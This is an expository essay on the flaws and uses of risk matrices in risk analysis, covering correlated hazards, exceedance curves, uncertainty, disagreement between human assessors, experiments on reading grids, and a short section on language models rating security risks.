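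The distinction between separate and conditional estimates also matters in a dispute about the formula. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that the correlations the formula leaves out can reverse its rankings. Ezell had objected that their toy examples proved nothing about full-scale analyses, and they reply that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

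They are right about the logic, and the two sites above illustrate the same point without any attackers. But a counterexample can't show how often rankings reverse in practice, and this one works only against averages estimated separately. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote the formula that Ezell and colleagues defended. It multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds "given that it occurs" and by the consequence of a successful attack. If analysts estimate each factor as worded, the product accounts for any correlation between them. Brown and Cox's main objection in that paper concerns attackers who know things the defender does not. They accept conventional methods for earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random.

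### Registers whose severe hazards are rare

When severe hazards are mostly rare, multiplying each hazard's own probability and loss is still valid, but a matrix that replaces those numbers with broad bands can rank the hazards worse than chance. Cox showed this in a 2008 article on matrices.

Suppose a company divides chances at 50 per cent and losses at £500,000, with a maximum loss of £1 million. Its two-by-two matrix rates a hazard as low if both factors are in the lower band, high if both are in the upper band, and medium otherwise. Let *p* be the chance and *c* the loss in millions of pounds, and suppose every hazard lies on the line *p* = 0.75 − *c*. Four of them might be:

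| Loss | Chance | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 65% | Medium | £65,000 |
| £300,000 | 45% | Low | £135,000 |
| £400,000 | 35% | Low | £140,000 |
| £600,000 | 15% | Medium | £90,000 |

The expected loss, *c*(0.75 − *c*), is greatest in the middle of the line, at *c* = 0.375, and falls towards both ends. The hazards in the middle are rated low because both their factors are in the lower band. As a result, every hazard rated low has a larger expected loss (above £125,000) than any hazard rated medium (£125,000 or less).

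If the losses are spread evenly from zero to £750,000, the matrix gives different ratings to 44 per cent of pairs and puts all of those pairs in the wrong order. Settling the ties by coin toss would get about 28 per cent of all pairs right, compared with 50 per cent from tossing a coin for every pair. In this sense such a matrix is "worse than useless", a phrase that Eight to Late repeats from Cox.

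Negative correlation alone is not enough to cause this. If the hazards lie on the line *p* = 1.25 − *c* instead, the correlation is just as strong, but the hazards in the middle have both factors in the upper band, so the matrix rates them high. They also have the largest expected losses, so the matrix correctly orders every pair of hazards with different ratings.

Narrower bands help too. With four equal bands on each scale, Cox's colouring correctly makes the middle of the original line yellow and both ends green. Multiplying band numbers from 1 to 4 also works for that line, giving 4 in the middle and 3 at the ends. But it fails again if the hazards lie on *p* = 0.6 − *c*. A 55 per cent chance of losing £50,000 then scores 3, while a 40 per cent chance of losing £200,000 scores only 2, although its expected loss is almost three times as large.

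### A test on blood infections

Real registers often combine frequent mild hazards with rare severe ones. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) attribute this partly to organisations working hardest to prevent the severe ones. They looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. They used frequencies among blood donors, except for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, for which they had to use the frequency in the whole population. They gave each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000 according to its category on a scale adapted from the NHS.

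Frequency and severity had a strong negative rank correlation of −0.81, but the matrix ranked no infection above a riskier one. The researchers multiplied frequency by severity and got risks of 90 for Epstein–Barr virus and 40 for cytomegalovirus, the two infections rated moderate, and no more than 3 for any of the ten rated low. However, the matrix tied those ten, although their risks differed about a thousandfold.

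The researchers found reversals only after adding four imaginary infections based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated moderate, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while the TT virus was rated low despite its higher risk of 3 by the data and 10 by the curve. They concluded that the problem is real but had limited practical scope in this case, and that organisations should keep using matrices, but more carefully.

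The study is a weak test of matrices, because the researchers calculated each risk from the same severity category that placed the infection on the grid. If they misjudged an infection's severity, the error would have affected both the rating and the figure they checked it against. The two reversals also depend on infections that do not exist. The study does show that a strong negative correlation need not produce a bad ranking, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

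Assigning numbers to the categories and using their product to place each risk on the matrix would not help in the two-by-two example, because any positive numbers that put the upper band above the lower one would still give the medium hazards a higher product than the low ones. Vatanpour and colleagues suggest this remedy, which drinking-water safety plans in Alberta use, and think it probably avoids results worse than chance. A company that suspects the pattern in the example would do better to estimate the actual chance and loss for a few hazards from the middle of its list, then check whether they belong below the others.

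### Losses that arrive together

Even correct expected losses don't show how likely hazards are to happen together. Suppose a company has ten sites, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing £1 million, and would go bankrupt if it lost more than £3 million in a year. Its expected loss is £100,000 a year, and the ten rows of its risk register are identical, whether or not the sites are connected. If the sites fail independently, the chance that four or more fail in a year and bankrupt the company is about two in a million. If they all depend on one power line and fail together, the company has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing £10 million and going bankrupt.

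RAND allows analysts to add expected damages of the same kind if the risks are independent. That condition is stricter than necessary, because expected losses can be added even when the hazards are strongly connected, as long as no loss is counted twice. Double counting is an easy mistake, though. Suppose a £10 million warehouse has a 1 per cent yearly chance of being destroyed by an earthquake and a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed by fire. Adding the two expected losses gives £200,000 a year. If the fires happen only when those earthquakes break the gas pipes, the correct figure is £100,000, since the warehouse can only be destroyed once.

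A shared cause can also produce a loss that doesn't appear in any single row of a risk register. The National Academies give the example of California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, a low-lying farming district with about 1,800 kilometres of fragile levees. A large earthquake would probably breach many kilometres of them at once and let in salt water from San Francisco Bay. The delta also supplies the aqueduct that carries 60 per cent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water. If the salt forced the aqueduct's intakes to close after the spring snowmelt, restoring the supply might take nine months. A register with one row per levee, each rated by the farmland behind it, would leave out what may be the largest loss.

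The shared cause may also be a mistaken assumption. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans, parts of the city's flood defences collapsed at water levels they were supposed to withstand, because the soil under them was weaker than engineers had expected. If engineers make the same wrong assumption about many sections of wall, those sections are likely to fail in the same storm, even if the engineers carefully estimated each section's probability of failure.

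Some methods treat these connections as a separate step. In *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007) use a formula much like threat × vulnerability × consequence for individual assets and add a simple model of the whole portfolio to make a first estimate of how the assets affect one another.

### Ranking hazards and choosing what to fund

When one control reduces several hazards, a ranked list is a poor guide to spending, even if the ranking is correct. For example, suppose a hospital can afford one safety project. Its top hazard has an expected loss of £12,000 a year, and fixing it would save £10,000. The next three hazards have expected losses of £8,000, £7,000 and £6,000, and all three involve power cuts. For the same price as fixing the top hazard, a second generator would save £5,000 on each of them, or £15,000 in total. A manager who starts at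 the top of the list would choose the smaller saving.

Ranking projects by how much they save would solve this problem only if the savings don't overlap. Suppose the hospital can now afford two projects. The generator saves £15,000, a battery system saves £14,000 and staff training saves £10,000. The generator and the batteries protect mostly the same equipment, so together they save only £18,000. The generator and the training together save £25,000. Ranking the projects by their separate savings would select the generator and the batteries, so the manager has to compare combinations instead. Brown and Cox similarly complain that the threat formula leaves out how much risk different sets of actions would remove for the money.

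Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, extends the argument to projects that might not work. If their benefits are correlated, funding them in ranked order can fail to maximise expected utility, the average value the decision-maker places on the possible outcomes. For example, suppose projects A and B each save 20 if a new type of sensor works and nothing if it doesn't, and the sensor has a 50 per cent chance of working. Project C has an independent 50 per cent chance of saving 18. The average savings are 10, 10 and 9, so a ranked list would choose A and B. This pair saves 20 on average but has a 50 per cent chance of saving nothing. A and C save 19 on average and have only a 25 per cent chance of saving nothing.

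A cautious board would probably prefer A and C, while a board that cared only about the average should follow the list. This part of Cox's argument depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk, unlike the problem of overlapping savings. Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which means choosing the best set of projects for the budget. Cox says that scoring systems for homeland security, environmental hazards, software flaws and business risks generally lead to worse recommendations because they don't account for these correlations.

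RAND defended spending roughly in proportion to risk when nothing better is available. It was writing about a federal programme that gave 50 urban areas $675 million in 2004 to prepare for terrorism. RAND agreed that money should ideally go where it reduces risk most cheaply. Even if New York faces a greater risk than Des Moines, an extra dollar might reduce risk more in Des Moines, because returns may fall as New York spends more. But nobody had the methods or data to compare the options, and RAND thought that places at higher risk probably had more and larger opportunities to reduce it.

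That is a sensible starting point for an organisation that knows little about its options, but it supports using estimates of expected loss, not multiplied ratings. It also becomes less reliable as the organisation spends more. Once a hospital has paid for the cheap improvements to its worst hazards, the hazards still at the top of the list may be expensive to reduce. The hospital usually knows the price of a generator and which equipment it would protect, so it can compare at least some of its options directly.

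## Reducing a range of outcomes to one number

A 10 per cent yearly chance of losing £1 million has an expected loss of £100,000 a year. So does a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of losing £1 billion. Even if these figures are exact and the factors in each product are uncorrelated, so that the multiplication is correct, a company would still want to know which hazard it faced. Over ten years, the first hazard has a 65 per cent chance of causing a £1 million loss at least once, and many companies could pay for that out of a year's profits. The second has only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a £1 billion loss, which would bankrupt most companies.

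### Kaplan and Garrick's curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, say that defining risk as probability times consequence is misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance. They prefer "probability *and* consequence", and define risk as the whole list of things that could happen, with the probability and damage of each. Expected loss is the average damage across that list, weighted by probability.

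An analyst can also draw the list of outcomes as a curve by sorting them from mildest to worst, then adding up the probabilities starting from the worst. The result, now called an exceedance curve, gives the chance of losing at least a given amount. Some of the best-known early examples come from the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which plotted how often air crashes, dam failures and other man-made accidents kill at least a given number of people.

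In a constructed example, an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. It costs £10,000 in 90 per cent of cases, £1 million in 9 per cent and £100 million in 1 per cent.

| Loss | Yearly chance of exactly this loss | Yearly chance of at least this loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 9% | 10% | £900 |
| £1 million | 0.9% | 1% | £9,000 |
| £100 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | £100,000 |

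The expected loss is £109,900 a year, which is also the area under the exceedance curve. The company has a 10 per cent chance of losing the first £10,000, a 1 per cent chance of losing the next £990,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the next £99 million. These layers add £1,000, £9,900 and £99,000 to the expected loss. Curves with very different shapes can have the same expected loss.

If one hazard's curve is never below another's, and is above it somewhere, anyone who prefers smaller losses should consider the first hazard the greater risk. The curves for the £1 million and £1 billion hazards cross, so neither is higher at every level of loss. A company can still compare each curve with the losses it is prepared to tolerate, as Krisper recommends. It might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing £1 million or more, but only a 0.001 per cent chance of losing £500 million or more. The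 £1 million hazard just meets these limits, but the £1 billion hazard's chance of causing a loss of £500 million or more is ten times the second limit.

### Typical, average and worst-case losses

A risk matrix plots each hazard as a single point, so the assessor has to choose which outcome to plot. MOD guidance lists this as a disadvantage of matrices and gives the example of a fire that could harm nobody or kill several people. For the constructed event, the choice changes the product by a factor of up to 10,000.

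| Outcome plotted | Chance used | Loss used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loss | 10% | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| Average loss | 10% | £1,099,000 | £109,900 |
| Worst case, with its own chance | 0.1% | £100 million | £100,000 |
| Worst case, with the chance of the whole event | 10% | £100 million | £10 million |

Pairing the worst case with the chance of the whole event is a mistake because it treats every occurrence as a catastrophe. Using the worst case's own chance is valid for that outcome, which here accounts for 91 per cent of the expected loss. If the worst case cost £2 million instead of £100 million, it would account for only 17 per cent.

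Organisations follow different conventions for choosing which outcome to rate. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes guidance on matrices, describes three: the worst case with all safeguards ignored, the average event with current safeguards, and the average event after planned improvements. Its worst case for a car crash is several deaths, rated as possibly likely, while its average crash is a single death, rated unlikely. Two departments that used different conventions could place the same danger in very different positions on the matrix.

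The British government avoids this by using one convention for every risk. Its national risk register plots a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Government defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to a government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this prevents assessors from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The likelihood rating also applies to the scenario plotted, since the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines it as the chance of that worst-case scenario. The UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025) pairs likelihood with impact in the same way.

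This is a sound rule for emergency planning, but it makes the ranking depend on which extremes assessors leave out. If they dismissed the £100 million outcome as too unlikely, they would plot a £1 million loss with a 0.9 per cent chance, giving a product of £9,000, about a twelfth of the true expected loss. A single scenario also leaves out milder and more severe versions of the same risk. The 2026 register's pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, though the government says the real share could be higher or lower. An engineering academy's review of the method, in another document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), asked whether the government should plan for several scenarios per risk, such as multiple pandemics.

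Plotting several outcomes separately would show more of the range, but someone then has to add them up. MOD warns that analysts can make a danger look smaller by "accident splitting", or listing one safety issue as several accidents. If a company divided the constructed event equally among ten departments, each would report an expected loss of £10,990. On a scale with tenfold bands, each entry would be one band lower than the original, although the company's total risk would be the same.

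Wolters Kluwer also warns that rare catastrophes can "fall off" a badly designed grid, and suggests giving the worst severity category top priority regardless of probability. That would prevent the £1 billion hazard from being overlooked, but it would give a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe the same priority as a one-in-a-billion one.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

The exceedance curve for the constructed event describes randomness, because the company knows every probability but not what will happen this year. In practice, the probabilities are uncertain too. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the two by using "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials and "probability" for how confident someone is.

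Suppose a factory can buy two types of valve. Long records show that 1 per cent of type A valves fail each year. Type B is new, and engineers think it equally likely that none will ever fail or that 2 per cent will fail each year. A valve of either type has a 1 per cent chance of failing in its first year, so if a failure costs £1 million, the expected loss for that year is £10,000 per valve for both types.

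In a factory with 100 valves, the chance of five or more failures in a year is about 0.3 per cent with type A and 2.5 per cent with type B, assuming the valves fail independently once the true rate is known. Suppose the factory can avoid failures altogether by paying £12,000 a year for a safer valve. That costs more than the £10,000 expected loss, so on the averages alone it should keep either type. But if it could test for type B's true failure rate, it would keep the valve if the rate was zero and replace it if the rate was 2 per cent. Its average cost would fall from £10,000 to £6,000, so the test would be worth up to £4,000 per valve each year for type B and nothing for type A.

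To show uncertainty of this kind, Kaplan and Garrick replace the single exceedance curve with a family of curves. An analyst who reads the frequency of losses of at least £1 million off the 90 per cent curve can be 90 per cent confident that the true frequency is no higher. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) argues that analysts should always give decision-makers their uncertainty in this form, and uses experiments on mice to show how wide it can be. If none of 100 mice falls ill after a low dose of a chemical, the true rate of illness is probably below about 3 per cent, but it could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

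*On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) ranks the family of curves last among the methods it compares. Its objections are that the curves are hard to interpret, that many researchers think a probability of a frequency is meaningless, and that the curves suggest analysts can quantify all uncertainty. The second objection seems too strong, since the engineers' beliefs about type B valves are easy to understand and affect a real decision. The third is harder to answer, because the curves cover only the uncertainties that someone thought to include. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for scenarios nobody has thought of and estimating its frequency from the fact that none has happened yet. That can put an upper limit on the frequency of common surprises, but a few decades without a surprise provide little evidence about events that happen once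 in 10,000 years.

### Showing the strength of knowledge

Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger and others propose describing the evidence in words or colours beside the probability. Aven's slides, *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, treat food as safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind it is strong enough. *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* gives as the reason that background assumptions can hide uncertainty. An analyst might calculate a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident on the assumption that a safety system works as designed. If there is a 1 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong, and the chance of an accident would then be 1 per cent, the overall chance is about one in 10,000, a thousand times the stated figure.

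A supporter of probability could reply that this calculation needed a probability that reflected the evidence better, not an extra rating. Kaplan takes a similar view and holds that people with the same evidence should reach the same probabilities. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect weak knowledge about rare catastrophes. Whichever view is right, the valve example favours showing the evidence, because both valves have a probability of 1 per cent and someone who sees only that figure can't tell which one is worth testing.

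Goerlandt and Reniers describe several ways to show the strength of the evidence on a diagram. One draws each hazard as a bubble that grows with the uncertainty. Another, from Aven, shows a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the loss, with a separate rating for the evidence. In both, uncertainty counts as low if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the models predict well. It counts as high if one or more of these is poor, and medium for cases in between.

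These definitions overlap. A hazard with good data, good models and agreed expert opinion but poor assumptions meets the scheme's definition of "high", but could also count as "in between". Goerlandt and Reniers treat each of the four kinds of evidence as either good or poor, and find that 14 of the 16 possible combinations could be medium or high. Requiring all four to be poor for a "high" rating removes the ambiguity but makes all 14 medium, so managers learn very little from the rating.

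They propose giving each kind of evidence its own traffic-light colour, separately for probability and consequence. This helps with shipping accidents, for example, where the chance of a collision can be highly uncertain even when there are good simulations of the damage. Their scheme still averages "strong" and "weak" ratings for features such as the quality and quantity of data, which raises the same problem as averaging any other ordinal ratings. A sentence such as "based on three incidents since 1990" would often be more useful than a colour.

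*The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* (Taarup, 2025) finds that Denmark's national assessment doesn't rate the strength of knowledge behind its individual threats, although experts have far more experience of storms than of nuclear accidents or space weather. Taarup concludes that the agency may give some threats too much or too little prominence, but doesn't identify any misplaced threats. In *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects for risk characterization*, Thekdi and Aven (2025) asked risk analysts to judge different ways of describing a risk. The descriptions they rated most appropriate included uncertainty and the strength of knowledge. The study doesn't show whether such descriptions help clients make better decisions. For organisations that keep a matrix, adding error bars, as MOD suggests, is an easy first step.

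### When expected loss is enough

The strongest reply to Kaplan and Garrick is that some decision-makers don't need the curve. If they consider every extra pound of loss equally bad, then two hazards with the same expected loss are equally bad to them. They can accept that a common nuisance differs from a rare disaster and still be willing to pay the same amount to remove either.

This attitude makes most sense for an organisation with many independent hazards, because its total loss will usually be close to the average. *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* gives the example of Norway, where about 250 people were killed in one year. That figure predicts the next year's deaths well, but the expected number of deaths from terrorism there is a much poorer prediction. *Contributions to risk management* calls expected values rational under portfolio theory, which considers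 risks together, but notes that economic evaluations based on them give little or no weight to caution.

The number of hazards needed for losses to average out depends on how widely each hazard's losses vary. An insurer would need 900 independent hazards like the £1 million one for the standard deviation of its total yearly losses to fall to a tenth of their average. It would need about a million hazards like the £1 billion one. A large insurer might cover 900 of the smaller hazards, but no single company faces a million independent hazards that could each cause a £1 billion loss.

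A board that fears bankruptcy might score a loss by its square, as in the earlier matrix example, which would make the £1 billion hazard a thousand times as bad as the £1 million one. Limited liability can instead make the £1 billion hazard the less serious one for shareholders. If the company is worth £50 million, they can lose no more than that, so their expected loss from the £1 billion hazard is only £5,000 a year. The other £95,000 falls on creditors, victims or the state.

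Kaplan and Garrick accept that a decision-maker can turn a whole curve into one number by weighting each loss by how bad it would be, but warn that this discards a great deal of information. The result also depends on the weights. In an earthquake example from Wall, a decision-maker who regards total costs above 20 units as a loss faces a significant risk, but if the dividing line is above about 27.8, the same forecast counts as an expected gain. Either calculation requires the full range of possible costs, which nobody can recover from the expected loss alone.

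Even a neutral decision-maker has trouble using the average when extreme losses dominate it. Suppose one in ten of the constructed event's £100 million losses costs £10 billion instead. This changes only one year in 10,000 but raises the expected loss from £109,900 to about £1.1 million. If one in ten of the £10 billion losses then costs £1 trillion, the expected loss rises to about £11 million. If the pattern never stopped, the average would be infinite. Real losses have some maximum, but the expected loss would depend almost entirely on the maximum the analyst chose. Past records are little help because, even in the original example, a company has a 90 per cent chance of going 100 years without a £100 million loss. An expected loss estimated from those records would be around £10,000 a year, less than a tenth of the true figure.

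As with the hospital's safety projects, a neutral board with a limited budget also needs to know how much it would cost to reduce each danger. Kaplan and Garrick therefore reject judging a risk acceptable or unacceptable in isolation, and ask what else the same money could achieve, perhaps in car safety or clean drinking water. The UK government's *National Security Risk Assessment* factsheet makes the related point that a higher priority doesn't automatically bring more resources, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough funding.

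Adding up losses also assumes that it doesn't matter who bears them. A flood that costs 1,000 households £1,000 each and a flood that costs ten households £100,000 each both do £1 million of damage. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 register says that age, mobility, poverty and renting all affect people's ability to escape a flood or protect their homes. Tenants, for example, may not have the right to install door barriers or move power sockets higher. A council could give more weight to poorer households' losses and then take the average, but it would first have to find out which households each flood would reach.

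## How people assign ratings and read matrices

All of these calculations start with someone choosing a rating, and two people can rate the same hazard differently. NPSA wants a matrix to "provide consistent results" whatever job its users do. According to an international standard on risk management, using a matrix is very subjective, with "significant variation between raters". Vatanpour and colleagues quote both NPSA and the standard.

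### Disagreement between assessors

People's ratings differ partly because they interpret probability words differently. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that intelligence analysts have read "serious possibility" as anything from a 20 per cent to an 80 per cent chance. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave very different numerical meanings to words such as "likely", even with the panel's definitions to hand. Two ward managers who both choose NPSA's "possible" may therefore have quite different chances in mind.

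Clearer labels help a little. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* surveyed people with experience of workplace safety about category names. The survey supported most of the names that earlier research had recommended, but the probability terms still needed improving.

CVSS users disagree on ratings even though they have definitions, a guide and worked examples. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who score software flaws with version 3.1. Each person scored four security problems from written descriptions. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70 per cent said the attack came over the network, which is the official answer, and 30 per cent said it was local to the victim's machine.

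Participants did worst on scope, the property that decides which CVSS formula applies. One said that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses". The researchers compared answers on five flaws. The official examples list the scope as "changed" for two of them and "unchanged" for three, but for all five, about 60 per cent of participants chose "unchanged" and 40 per cent "changed", so the answers had almost nothing to do with the flaw.

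Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, and 68 per cent of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed band. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the group had not become noticeably stricter or more lenient. If each rating independently had a 43 per cent chance of changing, about 68 per cent of people (1 − 0.57²) would change at least one of their two. This matches the observed figure, which suggests that the inconsistency was spread across the group rather than limited to a few careless people.

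These figures probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues chose properties that experts said were often disputed, and for the follow-up they picked the flaws that people had disagreed about more. A small change in score can also move a flaw from one band to another. People who score flaws for a living can also ask for help, and 55 per cent said that co-workers often or always review their scores.

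People who had used CVSS for longer were no better at matching the official answers, but those who consulted the documentation while scoring were. About 30 per cent had never read the documentation. One person admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack type just to force a low score. In that case the formula only turned an overall impression into a number, and asking for the impression directly would have worked as well.

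Organisations also disagree about scores. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the scores in the US national database with those from the organisations that register flaws, and finds that the differences depend partly on the type of organisation. Averaging can reduce random disagreement, but it can't remove a bias that most assessors share.

Disagreement between scoring systems is a separate matter, because systems that measure different things needn't agree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for prioritising security flaws and found that they agreed no better than chance. But one of the three, EPSS, predicts whether attackers will use a flaw, which CVSS isn't meant to do.

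People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Thomas and colleagues call this centring bias, and Wolters Kluwer repeats a figure of 75 per cent from their work. Suppose that three-quarters of ratings on a five-point scale are split evenly between two categories and the rest evenly among the other three. If likelihood and severity are independent, two hazards will fall in the same cell of the matrix about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if people used all five categories equally. Bunching doesn't prove bias, though, because most of a hospital's hazards may really be middling. Only a comparison with incident records would show whether its staff were avoiding the ends.

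### Reading a grid

Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on whether people understand matrices that others have filled in. They showed members of the British public one or two imaginary flood risks, using the likelihood bands from the national risk register. Some questions only required people to read the grid, such as "What is the likelihood of risk A?" Eighteen harder questions asked them to compare risks, such as which of two flood measures had cut the likelihood more.

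In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard grid, a grid of square cells, a grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph. Those shown a grid could read it well enough, averaging nearly 7 out of 8 on the easy questions. On the comparison questions, people averaged 7.6 out of 18 with the standard grid, 7.2 with the square one, 7.8 with the growing one and 7.2 with the text. Only those who saw the growing grid did significantly better than those who read the text, by about half a question.

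The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the axes. Half the participants saw categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The experiment also varied whether the categories were explained in a separate key or within the grid or text. The table gives the average number of correct comparisons out of 18.

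| Numbers | Explanation | Standard grid | Growing grid | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The category numbers mattered far more than the grid. Replacing ordinary numbering with steeper numbers raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, and a paragraph of text with the steeper numbers and a separate key did about as well as the best matrix. The steeper numbers helped because they show how much the likelihood changes between categories. Moving a risk from category 5 to category 4 cuts its likelihood by much more than moving another from 3 to 2, but with ordinary numbering both look like one step. With the steeper numbers, the first falls from 625 to 125 and the second from 25 to 5. The improvement remained when the researchers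 left out the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the axis.

The steeper numbers would also make multiplication roughly valid, because each number is proportional to the quantity it represents, apart from the rounding into bands. Britain's 2020 risk register adopted the growing cells, according to Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet on the research, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* But the 2026 register still numbers its likelihood bands from 1 to 5.

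The experiments are good evidence about the public, who sometimes see these grids, but weaker evidence about risk managers. In the first experiment, the design made no significant difference to people who had used matrices before, though there may have been too few of them to detect a difference. Participants also never had to compare more than two risks at once, and a grid might be more useful for a register of 95 entries than for a pair.

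Sutherland and colleagues also asked people to choose between reducing a flood's likelihood by one category and reducing its impact by one category, at the same cost. In the first experiment, about 55 per cent of choices favoured reducing the impact. Hillson's scheme also gives more weight to impact than to likelihood, but the preference in this experiment was slight.

### What colour does to a choice

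In randomised trials published in 2023, Proto and colleagues, from the same research group, tested whether coloured cells influence decisions. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in their leaflet that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use a matrix at work, were the most likely to do so. The leaflet gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't judge from it how strong the bias is.

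Even a modest bias could be expensive. In the company's three-by-three grid from the discussion of Cox's conditions, one measure might reduce a 35 per cent chance of losing £310,000 to 32 per cent, which saves £9,300 a year on average and turns the hazard from yellow to green. Another might reduce a 65 per cent chance of losing £500,000 to 35 per cent, which saves £150,000 a year on average but leaves the hazard yellow. A manager who reports the number of yellow hazards each year has a reason to choose the first measure, even without any perceptual bias.

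Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. That seems right for a public document, but an organisation that uses red to mean "stop work until someone has dealt with this" wants the colour to influence decisions, so it needs to colour the right cells.

The closest later evidence comes from hazard maps. In three experiments, Matzen (2025, *Transparent Risks Revisited*) found that people were more likely to evacuate when the map's bands were darker. This supports the general idea that shading changes how people respond to a risk, but it doesn't replicate the matrix result, which was about crossing a boundary between colours.

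### Whether matrices change real decisions

There is hardly any evidence on whether understanding a risk matrix leads to better choices. Sutherland and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, apart from some qualitative work, there were no experiments on how people perceive, use and understand risk matrices. Their own trials asked about imaginary floods. In the blood-infection test by Vatanpour and colleagues, nobody used the matrix to make a decision, so the results can't show whether a blood service with a matrix would have protected more patients than one without.

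David Ball and John Watt examined whether matrices are useful in a 2013 article on hazards in leisure and travel. They reported that assessors gave the same hazard very different ratings, and that much of the disagreement remained after long reflection. If people still disagree after discussing a hazard, its final rating may depend on who took part, which would weaken the common defence that a matrix works because people talk about it. Ball and Watt also objected to colouring a matrix by management priority, because the best use of resources depends on "far more than the two dimensions of likelihood and consequence" (quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues).

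Vatanpour and colleagues would still keep the matrix as a way to start a discussion, and Julian Talbot calls matrices one of the best practical tools available. Published research has not yet tested whether matrices improve or worsen real decisions. A hospital group could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same incident reports to 40 wards and having half fill in a matrix while the other half write down how often each type of incident happens and what it costs. After two years, it could compare how much harm each half had prevented for the money it spent.

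### Language models as assessors

Researchers have begun to ask whether language models could do the rating instead. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) showed 50 security and IT professionals a fictional supplier's answers to 18 questions about its computer security and had them rate the risk behind each answer from 0 to 10. Five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each rated the same answers five times.

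The professionals' average rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.81, so the answers that the professionals found more worrying mostly got higher ratings from the models too. Pinto and colleagues conclude that models systematically underestimate risk and shouldn't be used alone.

The first half of that conclusion goes too far. The supplier doesn't exist, so nobody can know its true risk, and the professionals may have overestimated it. They disagreed with one another. The standard deviation of their ratings for a single answer averaged 2.44, which is larger than the 1.66 gap between them and the models. The paper's text also says that every model differed significantly from the less senior professionals, but its table shows no significant difference for ChatGPT.

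The average ratings for the 18 answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.6, so the professionals disagreed about the same answer roughly four times as much as the answers differed from one another. Some of this disagreement must come from people who are strict or lenient about everything. Strictness doesn't affect a ranking when one person rates the whole list, but on many registers each department rates its own hazards, so a strict department's hazards will rise to the top whatever they are. Averaging reduces random error slowly. If a different group of ten professionals rated each answer, the random error in each average would still be about 0.8 (2.44 divided by the square root of 10), more than the typical difference between answers.

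Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, tested five models on a much larger set of over 31,000 recent software flaws. Performance varied by model and by CVSS property, and ChatGPT-5 had the highest precision. A model could quickly score a backlog of flaws. It could also apply one reading of "scope" consistently, which people don't, though that reading may be wrong. Matching human scores is a poor goal for a property on which people disagree this much.

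### When the estimates are numbers

People can also misjudge probabilities and losses. An assessor who has no idea whether a hazard is "possible" or "likely" learns nothing by writing 30 per cent instead. Numbers can even make things worse, because readers may overestimate their precision. Sutherland and colleagues raise this concern about their own 1-to-625 labels, though they think vague words do more damage.

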